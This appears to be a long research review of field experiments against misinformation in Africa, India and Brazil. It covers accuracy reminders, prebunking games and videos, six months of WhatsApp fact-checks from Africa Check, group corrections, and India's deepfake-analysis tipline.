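People may not need a lesson if they already know how to judge a post and only need reminding. *Battling the Coronavirus Infodemic Among Social Media Users in Kenya and Nigeria* (Offer-Westort, Rosenzweig and Athey, 2024) compared reminders, tips and labels among 7,498 Kenyans and 7,794 Nigerians. A chatbot on Facebook Messenger showed participants two true and two false posts about COVID-19 before the treatment and four new ones after it. The false posts recommended bogus ways to prevent or cure the disease. For each post, participants said whether they would share it publicly on their Facebook timeline and whether they would send it privately through Messenger.

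The researchers first tried 40 combinations of treatments on 4,761 people. An algorithm gradually assigned more participants to the combinations that were working best for people like them. The researchers then tested the four most promising treatments on 10,531 new participants. People who received no treatment wanted to share 46.6% of the false posts and 67.9% of the true ones through at least one of the two channels.

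| Treatment | Change in sharing false posts | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Fact-check flag on each false post | −0.6 points | −2.8 to +1.6 |
| Related articles beside each false post | +0.8 points | −1.4 to +3.0 |
| Reminder to consider accuracy | −2.3 points | −4.2 to −0.4 |
| Facebook's tips for spotting false news | −2.0 points | −4.1 to +0.2 |

The flags and related articles had no detectable effect, and the sample was large enough to make a reduction of more than about three points unlikely. This matters less for messaging apps than for public feeds, because WhatsApp could not easily add such labels to private chats.

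The accuracy reminder slightly reduced intended sharing of false posts, by 4.9% relative to the untreated group, or about one post in 43. It did not reduce sharing of true posts. Facebook's tips had almost the same estimated effect, but chance could explain it.

The two treatments seem to suit different people. Offer-Westort and colleagues used the first stage to predict who would respond better to which. Giving the reminder to about four fifths of participants and the tips to the rest would have reduced false sharing by an estimated 3.3 points. Among the fifth better suited to the tips, those who received them wanted to share 49.0% of the false posts, compared with 55.5% for those who received the reminder. These people had lower digital literacy on average, so it makes sense that they needed instruction more than a reminder. But the researchers had not registered this analysis in advance,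 and in Lahore, people with low digital literacy gained the least from training.

The reminder had a much smaller effect than the Kenyan text courses, which several differences between the trials could explain. A five-day course gives people more practice than one message. The course participants had also signed up to learn about misinformation, whereas the chatbot's treatments were hidden in a longer survey about social media. The reminder's effect is therefore less likely to reflect people's wish to please the researchers.

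### Games and videos in India

In *Gamified Inoculation Against Misinformation in India*, Harjani, Basol and colleagues (2023) tested whether a game in the style of Bad News would work for people who receive misinformation mainly on WhatsApp. They tested an adapted version with 757 people in north India. Compared with a control group, players did not rate misleading messages as less reliable and were no less willing to share them. Their confidence in their judgments was also no better placed.

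If the two groups were of equal size, the trial had an 80% chance of detecting an effect of about 0.2 standard deviations, so a smaller benefit is still possible. Harjani and colleagues attribute the disappointing result partly to how hard it is to adapt a game to another culture and do fieldwork in rural areas. The player has to pretend to be a manipulator, follow a story on a screen and work out the general lesson. Someone who rarely plays such games may struggle with the format before reaching the lesson.

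Videos require less effort from viewers. *Countering Misinformation in India through Prebunking* tested five funny films that researchers made with a well-known Indian influencer. Each film exposed one technique, such as taking a picture out of context or blaming a minority for a problem. The films were tested online, in two field studies with 4,272 and 1,676 people, and on YouTube with 129,710. Viewers only sometimes became better at recognising the techniques. A substantial benefit should have been easy to see in samples that large.

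The team then held focus groups and ran another trial to find out why. Most viewers found the videos entertaining and useful, but rating a series of social media posts was unfamiliar to them, so some may have learned more than the test measured. The same problem could affect the game trial. It does not fully explain the results, though, since the pupils in Bihar showed clear gains when interviewers asked them to rate claims one at a time.

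### Election lies in Brazil

Two Brazilian studies come closer to election conditions. Batista Pereira, Bueno and colleagues (2024), in *Inoculation Reduces Misinformation*, surveyed 1,000 people online shortly before the second round of São Paulo's 2020 mayoral election. They offered 575 of them a free three-month subscription to the newspaper *Folha de São Paulo*, which checks rumours. On 1 December, two days after the vote, the same people received an email that warned about fake news, linked to the paper's fact-checks and listed eight steps for spotting false stories.

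One to two weeks after the email, all participants judged four false rumours. The group that received the offer accepted fewer of them. The difference was 0.12 on a scale from 0 to 1, or about one rumour for every two people. This intent-to-treat effect averages over everyone who received the offer, and it is surprisingly large given that only 66 people activated the subscription. Just over half either activated it or opened the email, and the effect on them would have to be much larger.

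The estimate is questionable because, despite random assignment, the two groups already differed in how many rumours they believed, and more people dropped out of the treated group. The researchers still found an effect after adjusting for these problems, but the survey contained no true stories, so it could not measure how well people distinguished true stories from false ones.

Batista Pereira and colleagues ran a second study with a better design in early 2022. They sent only the email, achieved balanced groups, and added three true news items to seven false rumours. Of the 1,037 people in the first survey, 694 returned for the second. The email had a smaller effect on belief in rumours than in the first study, and the effect fell just short of statistical significance. Acceptance of true news did not change, and the gap between acceptance of true and false items widened significantly.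 One email can have a modest benefit for a few weeks without making people doubt true news, at least among Brazilians on an online survey panel. However, the second study took place outside a campaign, so it did not test the email amid the competing messages of an election.

Both emails taught general habits. In *Prebunking and credible source corrections increase election credibility*, Carey, Fogarty and colleagues (2025) instead tested the effect of giving people facts about election security. They surveyed 2,949 Brazilians online in February 2023. President Jair Bolsonaro had spent the previous year alleging that voting machines were insecure, and his supporters had stormed the Congress seven weeks before the survey. One group read articles that warned about false rumours, then answered specific fraud claims using information from Brazil's electoral court. Another read statements accepting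 the election result, mostly from Bolsonaro's allies. A third read about unrelated subjects.

The prebunking articles raised the share of participants confident in the 2022 result from 56.6% to 63.4% and lowered belief in false statements about the election from 29.4% to 23.6%. Among the third of participants who liked Bolsonaro most, confidence rose from 20.0% to 28.2%, so the people most inclined to believe the fraud claims did not reject the facts. The statements from Bolsonaro's allies raised confidence by a similar amount but did less to correct false beliefs.

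These results are encouraging for an election commission, but they show what happens when people read the message. Participants had to stay on each page for at least ten seconds and answer a question about it, with up to three attempts, whereas a voter can ignore a message on WhatsApp. The Brazilians had also been hearing about fraud for months, so the articles partly corrected old claims. Nobody tested them again later. In a parallel American experiment with 3,772 people, some effects on beliefs about fraud were still detectable weeks afterwards, though not consistently.

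In another American experiment, Carey and colleagues gave some participants election facts with a warning about people who might mislead them, and others the facts alone. Belief in false statements fell from 19.5% to 12.3% with the warning and to 10.6% without it. The facts alone improved five of six measures of confidence in elections and belief in fraud, while the facts with the warning significantly improved none. The two versions rarely differed enough to rule out chance, so the warning may have done no harm overall. But it made the facts less persuasive to Republicans on some measures, possibly because it sounded like the fact-checkers that many of them distrust. The warning, which is the first step of inoculation, may therefore be unnecessary when the teacher has useful facts to offer.

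Unlike lessons about editing flaws, facts of this kind could help against synthetic media that looks real. A voter who knows how officials test voting machines has a reason to doubt even a realistic AI-generated video of someone hacking one. But this works only for lies that the election commission can predict.

### Discernment or general scepticism

The Kenyan courses reduced the sharing of true posts almost as much as the sharing of false ones. Critics of inoculation argue that it similarly lowers belief in both true and false posts, and that many of its apparent successes reflect only general scepticism.

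Seabrooke and colleagues make the most detailed case, using signal detection methods on data from the Bad News experiments to separate discernment (the ability to tell true headlines from false ones) from scepticism. In the first and largest experiment, with about 14,000 players, scepticism rose by 0.40 SD and discernment by only 0.17 SD. Even the smaller gain is doubtful, because players already rated the true headlines close to the top of the scale before the game. An earlier review of all the available Bad News data found more scepticism without better discernment in all but two cases.

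The second exception came from India. Iyengar and colleagues tested 1,002 adults recruited through universities, and their ability to tell true headlines from fake ones improved by 0.45 SD after the game. But the study had no control group, and every participant saw one set of headlines before playing and another afterwards, so the second set may have been easier.

To check, Seabrooke and colleagues recruited 150 Indians online and used the same two sets of headlines, but swapped the order for about half of them. Participants did not get better at telling true headlines from false ones, and those who saw the headlines in the original order became more sceptical. The sample was large enough to reliably detect an effect of 0.30 SD, so the result is strong evidence against a gain of 0.45, though a small gain remains possible. Each test also contained only two true headlines, so it was a rough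 measure of how people treat real news.

The best evidence on the other side comes from newer games. *Psychological inoculation improves resilience to and reduces willingness to share vaccine misinformation* (Appel, Roozenbeek and colleagues, 2025) reports three randomised trials of a game called Bad Vaxx, with 2,326 people across the three. Players became better at telling manipulative posts about vaccines from ordinary ones and made better decisions about what to share. Seabrooke and colleagues' own table also includes an experiment with 882 people and no control group, in which discrimination improved by 0.19 SD after playing Bad News and scepticism fell slightly.

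Cappello (2026), in *Enhancing Media Literacy in Higher Education*, tested a Latin American version of Bad News on 301 students in Lima and found that players rated misinformation as less reliable. This result is harder to use because both better discernment and general scepticism would lower the ratings.

The critics are probably right about the original game, at least as a general defence, but their criticism does not apply to every kind of prebunking. The Brazilian email did not change belief in true news, and the election facts made people more likely to accept true statements and less likely to accept false ones. The accuracy reminder on Messenger did not reduce the sharing of true posts.

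However, the gains are clearest when the test resembles the lesson. Carey and colleagues asked about the same election procedures that their articles explained, and Bad Vaxx players judged posts about vaccines. Voters need to be prepared for deepfakes that nobody has seen yet, but the broad lessons meant to prepare people for unfamiliar tricks have a weaker record. The main exception is the Bihar course, where pupils applied what they had learned about health to political stories, but it took four months and required a teacher.

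Feedback may also help. In another experiment listed in Seabrooke and colleagues' table, people who played Bad News and then did exercises with feedback improved by 0.06 SD at telling headlines apart, while people who only played the game did not improve. The gain is tiny, but it is in the same direction as the result of the feedback experiment in Lahore.

### From a survey answer to a forwarded message

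Most of the African evidence is about what people say they would share. Kenyans who took no course said they would share more than half of the misleading posts, but hardly anyone forwards half the messages they receive. A 17-point fall in a survey therefore cannot mean a 17-point fall in real chats. The relative reduction might be similar, but no trial has shown that it is.

Participants may also have given the answers they thought the researchers wanted. The Kenyan courses taught people for five days to think before sharing, and the last day's message linked to a survey about sharing. Offer-Westort and colleagues checked their data for this problem. They expected experienced users to guess the study's purpose most quickly, so if participants were trying to please the researchers, the treatments should look most effective among those users. They found the opposite, which is some reassurance,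 but even people with little digital literacy could guess that researchers disapprove of sharing false cures.

Offer-Westort and colleagues point out that stated intentions correlate with what people share online. There is also some direct evidence from Twitter, where researchers messaged 5,482 users who had previously shared news from misleading sites and prompted them to think about accuracy. The quality of the news they shared improved. But tweets are public, and the Messenger experiment suggests that people behave differently in private. Without treatment, its participants were more willing to send false posts privately (41.9%) than to put them on their timelines (38.7%), but less willing to share true posts privately (58.6%) than publicly (61.5%).

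The accuracy reminder reduced public sharing of false posts by 2.5 points and private sharing by 1.8 points, but only the public effect was statistically significant. The two estimates are too close to show that the reminder works less well in private. Offer-Westort and colleagues plausibly suggest that it might, because a reminder about accuracy may also remind people that their friends value it, which matters more when everyone they know can see the post.

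Someone forwarding a warning to a sister has less to lose by being wrong, and may feel that staying silent is riskier. The poorer Pakistanis whom Sohail and colleagues interviewed described forwarding warnings as a duty to protect others. A course that teaches people to pause could weaken that impulse, but a survey about posts from strangers does not test this. Volunteers in India and Brazil have donated messages from their groups for other studies. Researchers could ask participants to do the same before and after a course, and count what they forwarded.

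## Six months of fact-checks sent by WhatsApp in South Africa

The phone lessons in Kenya and Brazil lasted a few days at most, while the four-month course in Bihar needed a classroom and a teacher. In *Sustaining Exposure to Fact-Checks*, Bowles, Croke and colleagues (2025) tested a programme that lasted as long as a course but cost little more than a text message. They worked with Africa Check, the first fact-checking organisation in sub-Saharan Africa, which sent people a few fact-checks on WhatsApp every two weeks for six months.

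A fact-check normally corrects one claim. Bowles and colleagues expected regular fact-checks to do more, because people who repeatedly see a checker expose rumours might learn to judge other rumours for themselves. The fact-checks would then also work as prebunking, without anyone having to attend a class.

### How the experiment worked

The researchers recruited adults through Facebook advertisements for a study of misinformation between October 2020 and September 2021. Participants had to use WhatsApp and understand English. Their average age was 28, 61% were women, and 76% lived in cities. They resembled South African social media users, but not the older and more rural part of the electorate.

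A comparison group received no fact-checks. The researchers randomly assigned everyone else to one of four formats, all covering the same three claims each fortnight:

- **Text:** a one-sentence verdict on each claim, with a link to Africa Check's article about it.
- **Long podcast:** six to eight minutes of lively conversation in which two hosts explained how they had checked each claim. This was Africa Check's existing show, *What's Crap on WhatsApp?*
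- **Short podcast:** a version of four to six minutes, with less about the checking.
- **Empathetic podcast:** the long version, with added remarks that fear and concern for loved ones can lead people to believe a rumour.

The fact-checks covered about 39 claims over six months, most of them false. One was that a provincial premier's daughter had won a vaccine contract worth 200 million rand. Another involved an artist's Photoshopped picture of an elephant-shaped mountain.

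Participants could also take a six-question quiz every four weeks. They earned 10 rand (about $0.62) for completing it and another 10 rand for getting at least four questions right. The quiz covered the fact-checks for 83% of the people who received them, and popular culture for the other 17% and the comparison group. Everyone could earn the same amount, but only the people quizzed on the fact-checks had a financial reason to read or listen to them.

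### Half the participants left

| Stage | People |
|---|---|
| Completed the first survey | 11,672 |
| Met the conditions for enrolment | 8,947 |
| Continued long enough to see their assignment | 7,331 |
| Completed the final survey | 4,543 |

To enrol, people had to answer a few easy questions correctly, such as what year it was, and add Africa Check's number to their contacts. Only 51% of those who enrolled completed the final survey. Dropout was similar in every group, so comparing them is still fair. But the results come from unusually persistent people, who took 88% of the monthly quizzes on average.

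Bowles and colleagues call their estimates intent-to-treat effects, but the estimates exclude people who left the study. They include people who ignored the messages. If those who left gained nothing, the average effect on everyone who enrolled would be about half of each figure below.

### From remembering fact-checks to judging new stories

The less closely a test was related to what Africa Check had sent, the smaller the effect. The table gives the results for all formats combined, from the online appendix to *Sustaining Exposure to Fact-checks*. All figures are in standard deviations relative to the comparison group.

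| Outcome | With fact-check quizzes | With popular-culture quizzes |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge of recent fact-checks | +0.41 | +0.12 |
| Knowledge of how to verify a claim | +0.10 | +0.05 |
| Scepticism of conspiracy theories | +0.11 | −0.01 |
| Discernment on new stories | +0.06 | +0.05 |
| How often people verify what they see | −0.04 | −0.03 |
| Use of social media for news | −0.01 | −0.02 |

People who received fact-check quizzes correctly answered about half of the questions on recent fact-checks, compared with 40% in the comparison group. This shows that they had paid attention and remembered some of what they read or heard.

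The gain in verification knowledge came partly from learning that fact-checkers exist. Participants were about five percentage points more likely than the comparison group to say they could check a claim by consulting a fact-checker. They were also seven points more likely to mention reverse image search, which only 11% of that group mentioned.

The conspiracy theories included claims that Nelson Mandela died in 1985 and that COVID-19 vaccines contain microchips. Africa Check had not covered any of them during the study, so participants could not simply repeat its verdicts. But all four theories were false, and after six months of fact-checks that mostly ended in "false", some people may have become quicker to reject any surprising claim. The researchers had also not registered the conspiracy theory outcome in advance.

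The discernment test is more informative because it included true stories as well as false ones, though only two of each. One false story was that nearly all restaurant workers in South Africa were foreign. The gain of 0.06 SD would move an average person from the 50th to about the 52nd percentile of the comparison group. On the five-point scale participants used, the comparison group rated true stories about 0.9 points higher than false ones, and the fact-checks widened that gap by roughly 0.09 points.

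Even this small gain is uncertain. Bowles and colleagues call it statistically significant, but they tested only for an effect in the predicted direction (a one-sided test). An ordinary 95% confidence interval runs from just below zero to 0.13 SD. The upper end is still well below the 0.32 SD gain from the course in Bihar, although the two studies used different questions.

Participants' gain in discernment came from rejecting false stories, and they trusted radio and television news as much as before. But their belief in one of the two true stories, that alcohol weakens the body's ability to fight COVID-19, fell by about 0.12 points on the five-point scale, while their belief in the other barely changed. With so few true stories, the test cannot show how participants would treat the ordinary, mostly true messages in a family chat.

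The researchers had also planned to test whether people paid attention to sources, by randomly varying the organisation named beside each story. They left out this analysis because nearly half the batches of participants were mistakenly shown only one version. The result would have helped judge the danger from synthetic media, because a cloned voice persuades people by imitating a source they trust.

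### Knowing how to check without checking more

People who received the links opened about 11% of them, or about four articles per person over six months. Most people read only the WhatsApp message, which already gave the verdict. Mobile data is expensive in South Africa, and many people buy packages that cover only social media, so opening a web page can cost more than reading a message.

Participants also reported checking other claims no more often than before. The text group reported verifying what they saw slightly less often than the comparison group, by 0.13 SD. They may have felt that Africa Check was checking claims for them. Participants in every format group became more likely to name Africa Check as a place to verify stories and less likely to name traditional media.

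Participants who were sent the fact-checks submitted more requests to Africa Check than the comparison group did, and the text group submitted the most. This change in behaviour was measured without relying on survey answers. However, each delivery invited participants to send in anything they wanted checked, including pictures and videos, and the comparison group never received these invitations. The increase may therefore show only that people respond to being asked, though even that would be useful to anyone running a tipline.

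The evidence on sharing is weaker. The text and empathetic podcast groups said they shared other people's social media content less often, by 0.09 and 0.07 SD, but both results depend on one-sided tests. The researchers left WhatsApp out of their sharing measures because they had used it to deliver the fact-checks, so they did not measure whether people forwarded fewer rumours in its private chats, where outsiders cannot intervene.

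### Why short texts worked as well as podcasts

Bowles and colleagues had predicted that podcasts would work better than texts because they are more entertaining and explain more. The table shows the results by format for people who were given fact-check quizzes, again in standard deviations.

| Format | Knowledge of fact-checks | Knowledge of how to verify | Scepticism of conspiracy theories | Discernment |
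|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text | +0.34 | +0.18 | +0.11 | +0.11 |
| Short podcast | +0.39 | +0.12 | +0.05 | +0.03 |
| Long podcast | +0.38 | +0.03 | +0.13 | 0.00 |
| Empathetic podcast | +0.51 | +0.11 | +0.17 | +0.14 |

Podcast listeners remembered at least as much about the fact-checks as people who received texts, so they probably did not score lower on discernment because they ignored what they received. A blunt one-sentence verdict may leave a clearer lesson than several minutes of conversation. In a related explanation, the researchers told EGAP, a research network, that they think some busy people will take in a fact-check only during a break, while others like a longer programme but keep listening only if it appeals to their feelings.

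The podcast groups also received a short written summary of the fact-checks, without the links, so the comparison is not simply between text and audio. The long podcast added several minutes of explanation to much the same text, apparently with no benefit for discernment. It is unclear why adding a podcast would cancel out the effect of the text. People may have skipped the summary because the researchers had told them to expect a podcast, or the difference may be due to chance. The text group was the smallest, with about 780 people at the start according to J-PAL's *Combating Misinformation using Fact-Checking via WhatsApp in South Africa*, compared with more than 1,500 for each podcast. The confidence intervals for the text and the long podcast overlap considerably.

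The case for the empathetic podcast is stronger. Its listeners were better at telling true stories from false ones than those who heard the otherwise identical long podcast, and their advantage on false stories is hard to attribute to chance. The added remarks told listeners, for example, that a rumour about gas heaters might make them fear for their families and want to pass on a warning. Poorer Pakistanis interviewed by Sohail and colleagues gave the same reason for forwarding messages. People may accept a lesson more easily if it treats this impulse as reasonable than if it treats those who forward rumours as foolish.

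For a large programme, a text is still the obvious choice because it costs little to produce, works on a slow connection and did about as well as the best podcast. But the podcasts were better at teaching a particular technique. They raised the share of people who mentioned reverse image search by seven to nine points, compared with four for the text.

### Will people read fact-checks if nobody pays them?

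People whose quizzes were about popular culture received the same fact-checks but learned less than a third as much about them. They became no more sceptical of conspiracy theories. Bowles and colleagues conclude that it is hard to interest people in fact-checks without an incentive.

This conclusion is convincing for knowledge but not for discernment, where the two estimates were almost identical (0.06 and 0.05 SD). The group given popular-culture quizzes was much smaller, so chance could easily explain its result. The experiment therefore provides only weak evidence that people's judgement of new stories improved, and does not show that payment improved it.

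Practice, as well as payment, may explain why the quizzes helped. Trying to recall something makes it easier to remember later, and people who had taken fact-check quizzes throughout the study faced similar questions in the final survey. A third group taking unpaid fact-check quizzes would have separated the two effects. If practice matters most, a voluntary programme could use unpaid quizzes, although fewer people might take them.

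People's stated interest in the podcast is a poor guide to whether they listen. In the comparison group, 75% said they would like to subscribe, but saying yes at the end of a survey takes little effort. Among people who received podcasts, about 56% of those given fact-check quizzes said they listened to the show, compared with about 45% of those given popular-culture quizzes. About 20% of the comparison group also said they listened. The two quiz groups differed much more in what they had learned, which suggests that many people listened carelessly or not at all.

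There is some evidence that people can get into the habit of following fact-checks. After six months of fact-check quizzes, 89% of participants wanted to subscribe, 14 points more than in the comparison group. Bowles and colleagues see this as latent demand that an initial push could bring out. They do not report whether these people kept listening after the payments stopped.

Paying voters on a national scale would be expensive. Someone who passed four monthly quizzes earned 80 rand, or about $5, so paying a million such people would cost $5 million, not counting the cost of producing the fact-checks. Payments would also attract people who only want the money. Even the participants with no financial incentive to read the fact-checks had answered an advertisement about misinformation, saved Africa Check's number and earned money for staying in the study. An ordinary voter who receives an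 unexpected message from a fact-checker would probably be less attentive.

One alternative is to send fact-checks through people whom voters already follow. Several members of the team describe a test of this in *Harnessing social media influencers or using X ads to combat misinformation?* (Bandiera, Barrutia and colleagues, 2024). They recruited 302 journalists, activists and others with sizeable Twitter followings in Kenya and South Africa, and asked a random half to post one fact-check and one digital literacy video a week for eight weeks. Willing people were hard to find. The researchers started with about 2,000 accounts, but Africa Check considered only around 150 suitable, and the researchers had to loosen their criteria. A pilot showed that the influencers also needed payment to post the material. The plan therefore pays the messengers instead of the audience, which is much cheaper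 if one messenger reaches thousands of people. The paper contains no results yet, and the researchers will measure what followers do on Twitter, not what they forward in private.

The South African study grew out of the same researchers' earlier project in Zimbabwe with Kubatana, a civil society organisation. The researchers told EGAP that they first wanted to test a WhatsApp chatbot that Zimbabweans could use to check suspicious messages. They asked Africa Check to help choose which rumours the chatbot should cover, and Africa Check asked them to evaluate its own programmes as well. A chatbot answers questions when people have them, whereas Africa Check sent its fact-checks whether or not recipients were curious. A chatbot therefore depends even more on people's interest in checking, and it does not help those who never doubt the messages they receive.

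### Fact-checks that helped the government

Participants who received fact-checks also became more favourable to the government. Their combined score on questions about its performance, trust in what officials say and voting intentions rose by 0.06 standard deviations, as large as the gain in discernment.

About 20% of the comparison group said they would vote for the national governing party if there were an election the next day. The figure was 4.5 percentage points higher in the text group, with a margin of error of about five points either way. Support for the party governing their province was six points higher in the text group, with a similar margin. The African National Congress then governed the country and eight of the nine provinces, so both questions mostly measured support for the same party.

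Bowles and colleagues had predicted this effect. Many of the political rumours that Africa Check examined accused the government of corruption or incompetence, so correcting them often made the government look better. The texts also increased people's willingness to follow the government's COVID-19 advice by 0.16 standard deviations. The researchers describe both changes as signs that fact-checks can restore trust in the state.

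But better judgement is unlikely to be the whole explanation. People given popular-culture quizzes learned much less from the fact-checks, yet their view of the government improved by 0.10 SD, at least as much as among people given fact-check quizzes. Perhaps glancing at a series of messages that called accusations false was enough to improve the government's image. The improvement may also be due to chance, since the text, the short podcast and the empathetic podcast had quite different effects on this measure, and the podcast that improved discernment most had almost no effect on views of the government.

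A fact-checking programme can choose claims by the same rule for every party, apply the same standard of evidence to each, and still help one party more than others. If most of the popular rumours in a given month attack the government, accurate corrections will help the government more than its rivals. The corrections aren't biased if the same rules apply to every party, even though the benefits are unequal. Leaving false accusations uncorrected would also affect the vote.

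An opposition party would still have reason to object, especially if the state paid for the messages. A shift of four or five points could decide a close election, and voters could not easily tell whether the sender had chosen the claims fairly. The risk was small in the experiment because it involved only a few thousand people across the country, though some received fact-checks during the campaign for the November 2021 municipal elections. A national programme would reach millions, so an independent organisation should choose the claims by a published rule and report how many concern each party. Researchers should also measure the effect on voting intentions before the programme begins.

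Fact-checks might also make people dismiss true accusations against politicians, a danger the experiment did not test. People who have read many messages debunking corruption rumours might reject a genuine recording of a minister taking a bribe, particularly now that anyone can claim a recording is AI-generated. Neither of the true stories in the discernment test accused the government of anything. Adding a few well-documented scandals would show whether participants had become better at judging accusations or just more trusting of the people in power.

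### Nothing yet on whether the effects last

Bowles and colleagues describe the effects as durable, but their final survey came at the end of the six months of messages, so it can't show whether the effects lasted after the programme stopped. The online appendix reports broadly similar results from an earlier, shorter survey but gives no figures. If the effects were already as large partway through, the later months may have added little, and a shorter programme might do as well.

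Bowles (2022) registered a follow-up study, *Does the effect of repeated exposure to fact-checks to combat misinformation vary*, to test whether the effects lasted. A grant was to pay for a survey of the same participants about nine months after the messages ended. The registry entry, last updated in October 2022, describes the study as ongoing and lists no results. The nearest comparison is Bihar, where about 80% of a larger gain in discernment remained after four months, but pupils there had spent hours in class.

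An election programme could avoid the question by continuing to send messages until polling day, but timing would still be a problem. If messages went out every two weeks, a deepfake that appeared just after one would circulate for almost two weeks before the next. Bandiera and colleagues note that fact-checks usually come out when a rumour is already losing popularity, and that they spread much less widely than the rumour did. If a fake came out in the last days of a campaign, voters would have to rely on the general judgement they had learned from earlier messages. The South African experiment found its smallest gain in that judgement, and tested it with written statements rather than recordings or pictures. A fact-checker could send an extra message on the eve of the vote, but it would reach only subscribers, and the people most likely to believe the fake may not have signed up.

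## Corrections by group members and by a deepfake helpline in India

The other members of a WhatsApp group see a fake as soon as it arrives, and any of them can reply within minutes or forward it to a tipline and share the verdict with the group. A fact-checker who writes to subscribers every two weeks, by contrast, can easily miss a fake that appears just before a vote. Encryption does not prevent members from making these corrections, because they can already read the group's messages.

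### A doubt posted in the group

Badrinathan, who ran the Gaya experiment, and the political scientist Simon Chauchard tested replies of this kind in an online experiment with about 5,100 people in India, described in *'I Don't Think That's True, Bro!' Social corrections of misinformation in India* (2023). Participants saw a simulated WhatsApp conversation in which one member passed on a false claim. In some versions another member corrected it, either by simply expressing doubt or by citing a source.

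The corrections substantially reduced belief in the claims, even those closely tied to group identities. Citing a source improved the correction in only a minority of cases. *How To Be A Fact Checking Warrior On WhatsApp?* (Chowdhury, 2020) covered early results for the Indian fact-checking site BOOM. An account of the early results in ThePrint suggests that the frequency of corrections may matter more than their sophistication, and that WhatsApp could add a simple option for expressing doubt.

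Political loyalty did not systematically weaken the effect of the corrections. BJP supporters in Gaya had seemed to resist their lesson, but the evidence for that was shaky, so there may be little difference to explain. If there is one, perhaps partisans find less to argue with in a brief remark from another group member than in a stranger's lesson on four rumours.

The finding about sources suggests that people can usefully question a message even when they have no time to research it. But if people give way to a doubt that comes with no evidence, they may do so just as easily when the message is true. A party worker could, for example, dismiss a genuine recording as AI-generated without offering any evidence. Badrinathan and Chauchard report effects only on belief in misinformation, so their results don't show whether true messages are also at risk.

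The early results are from January 2020, before convincing voice clones were cheap. A friend's doubt may not be enough to change the mind of someone who believes they have heard a candidate say something.

### Why relatives stay silent

The researchers wrote the corrections in the experiment, but in a real group somebody has to volunteer, and there are few good figures on how often people do. The limited evidence suggests that people are reluctant. The group administrators whom Shahid and colleagues interviewed often held back from correcting others, and the classes in Bihar did not make pupils more likely to say they would correct a friend.

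First Draft's *How to talk to family and friends about that misleading WhatsApp message* advises people to be courteous and patient and not to expect an immediate change of mind. It also recommends giving sources, and cites a 2016 study on Zika rumours in support. The advice about sources is somewhat at odds with the Indian experiment, but a source may still make a correction easier to post, since the person posting it can blame the fact-checker for the disagreement.

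Shahi and Hale (2025), in *WhatsApp Tiplines and Multilingual Claims in the 2021 Indian Assembly Elections*, cite research in which WhatsApp users often passed on debunks they received from people close to them. Family ties can discourage a niece from challenging her aunt, but if she does, the same ties may lead other relatives to forward her correction.

### How a tipline handles a suspicious recording

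A group member who is unsure can ask a tipline first. In India, the Deepfakes Analysis Unit (DAU) runs one for suspected AI audio and video. The Misinformation Combat Alliance, which includes Indian fact-checking organisations, set up the unit with Meta's support. Meta's *MCA’s WhatsApp Helpline* (2024) announced the plan in February 2024, and the tipline opened in March, less than a month before voting began in the general election. The alliance, now called the Trusted Information Alliance, still lists the unit among its initiatives.

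Raina, the unit's head, describes the process in *Year of elections*. The following sequence combines that account with Shahi and Hale's general explanation of tiplines.

1. **Forwarding.** A user sends the recording to the tipline's WhatsApp number. A bot guides them through the submission and offers short videos, in four languages, on how to recognise synthetic media.
2. **Matching.** Software looks for the same item among earlier submissions. If a fact-checker has already dealt with it, a tipline can return the verdict at once. The Deepfakes Analysis Unit uses an open-source engine, Feluda, to search for and group similar media files.
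3. **First review.** Staff examine the recording, and if they suspect AI they run it through several detection tools.
4. **Expert analysis.** If at least three tools indicate AI manipulation, the unit sends the recording to outside forensic and detection specialists.
5. **Reply.** The unit writes a report, publishes it on its website and sends it to the user who asked.

Matching matters because many people ask about the same thing in slightly different forms. *Tiplines to Combat Misinformation on Encrypted Platforms* (Kazemi, Garimella and colleagues, 2021) describes how to match texts, using messages from a tipline for India's 2019 general election. A language model converted each message into a list of numbers representing its meaning, and the researchers grouped messages whose numbers were similar enough. This reduced 37,823 different texts to 20,856 groups. A journalist checked samples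 from 559 of the larger groups and found that 98% of those groups contained a single claim.

The DAU reports on whether a recording is authentic. Its partners, twelve media organisations when Raina wrote, check whether the recording's claims are true, and the unit includes their fact-checks in its reply. Voters need both answers, since a politician can say something false in a genuine video.

The three-tool rule is a compromise between missing fakes and wrongly flagging genuine recordings. Suppose the unit runs five tools, each of which catches 60% of fakes and wrongly flags 10% of genuine recordings, and their mistakes are unrelated. At least three tools will flag a genuine recording less than 1% of the time, but they will flag a fake only 68% of the time, so nearly a third of fakes never reach the experts. In practice the tools' mistakes are probably related, because one noisy soundtrack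 can confuse several of them. The rule would then miss more fakes and wrongly flag more genuine recordings.

Tattle's *What is the DAU* (2026), by the organisation that built the unit's software, lists contradictory results from detection tools among the difficulties of organising the unit's data. Tech Policy Press' *Five Things 2025 Taught Us About AI Deception and Detection* describes a case elsewhere in which ordinary graphics laid over a video caused a false alarm that lasted until experts explained them. It also reports that fakes are exceptionally hard to detect when AI has replaced only a small part of a photograph.

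A published verdict can look more precise than it is. SEE Check's *Fake Video Misuses Identity and Image of Actor Boris Cavazza* describes how the DAU helped a Slovenian fact-checker by analysing a fake medical advertisement. Audio software showed that 83% of the sound deviated from natural human speech. A relative who receives the report might well misread this as an 83% probability that the video is fake. The analysts also looked for visual signs of manipulation before reaching their conclusion.

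An AI chatbot is a poor substitute for this work, although asking one would be quicker. Ahmed (2026), in *LLMs Are Still Making Election Deepfakes Just Days Before the US Midterms*, describes tests that the Brennan Center, an American policy institute, ran between February and August 2026. Most of the chatbots could not identify AI-generated images, audio or video, even those they had made themselves. However, they consistently disputed election conspiracy theories. A voter could therefore get useful help with a claim that voting machines are rigged, but bad advice about whether a recording of an official confessing to the rigging is authentic.

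### Cloned voices over ordinary video

The unit received hundreds of different audio and video files around the 2024 general election, most of them videos. Manipulated videos with synthetic soundtracks outnumbered deepfakes, according to the World Economic Forum article. Typically someone had put an AI voice over footage, sometimes also altering the speaker's lips to match.

This method requires faking only the words, because real footage of a well-known politician is easy to find. In GIJN's *How to Identify and Investigate AI Audio Deepfakes*, the Ukrainian fact-checking trainer Olga Yurkova explains that audio fakes are cheaper and easier to make than deepfake videos, and that voice generators were more advanced than video generators. A recording can also mislead without AI. First Draft's article mentions a popular WhatsApp clip about the coronavirus that people falsely attributed to the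 doctor Devi Shetty.

Audio is also harder for the DAU to judge. Raina reports that detection tools perform poorly when music or background noise accompanies the voice, as it often does in campaign videos. Identifying the software that made a clip can at least help stop one source of fakes. After the DAU referred cases to ElevenLabs, which makes voice-cloning software, the company banned a series of users.

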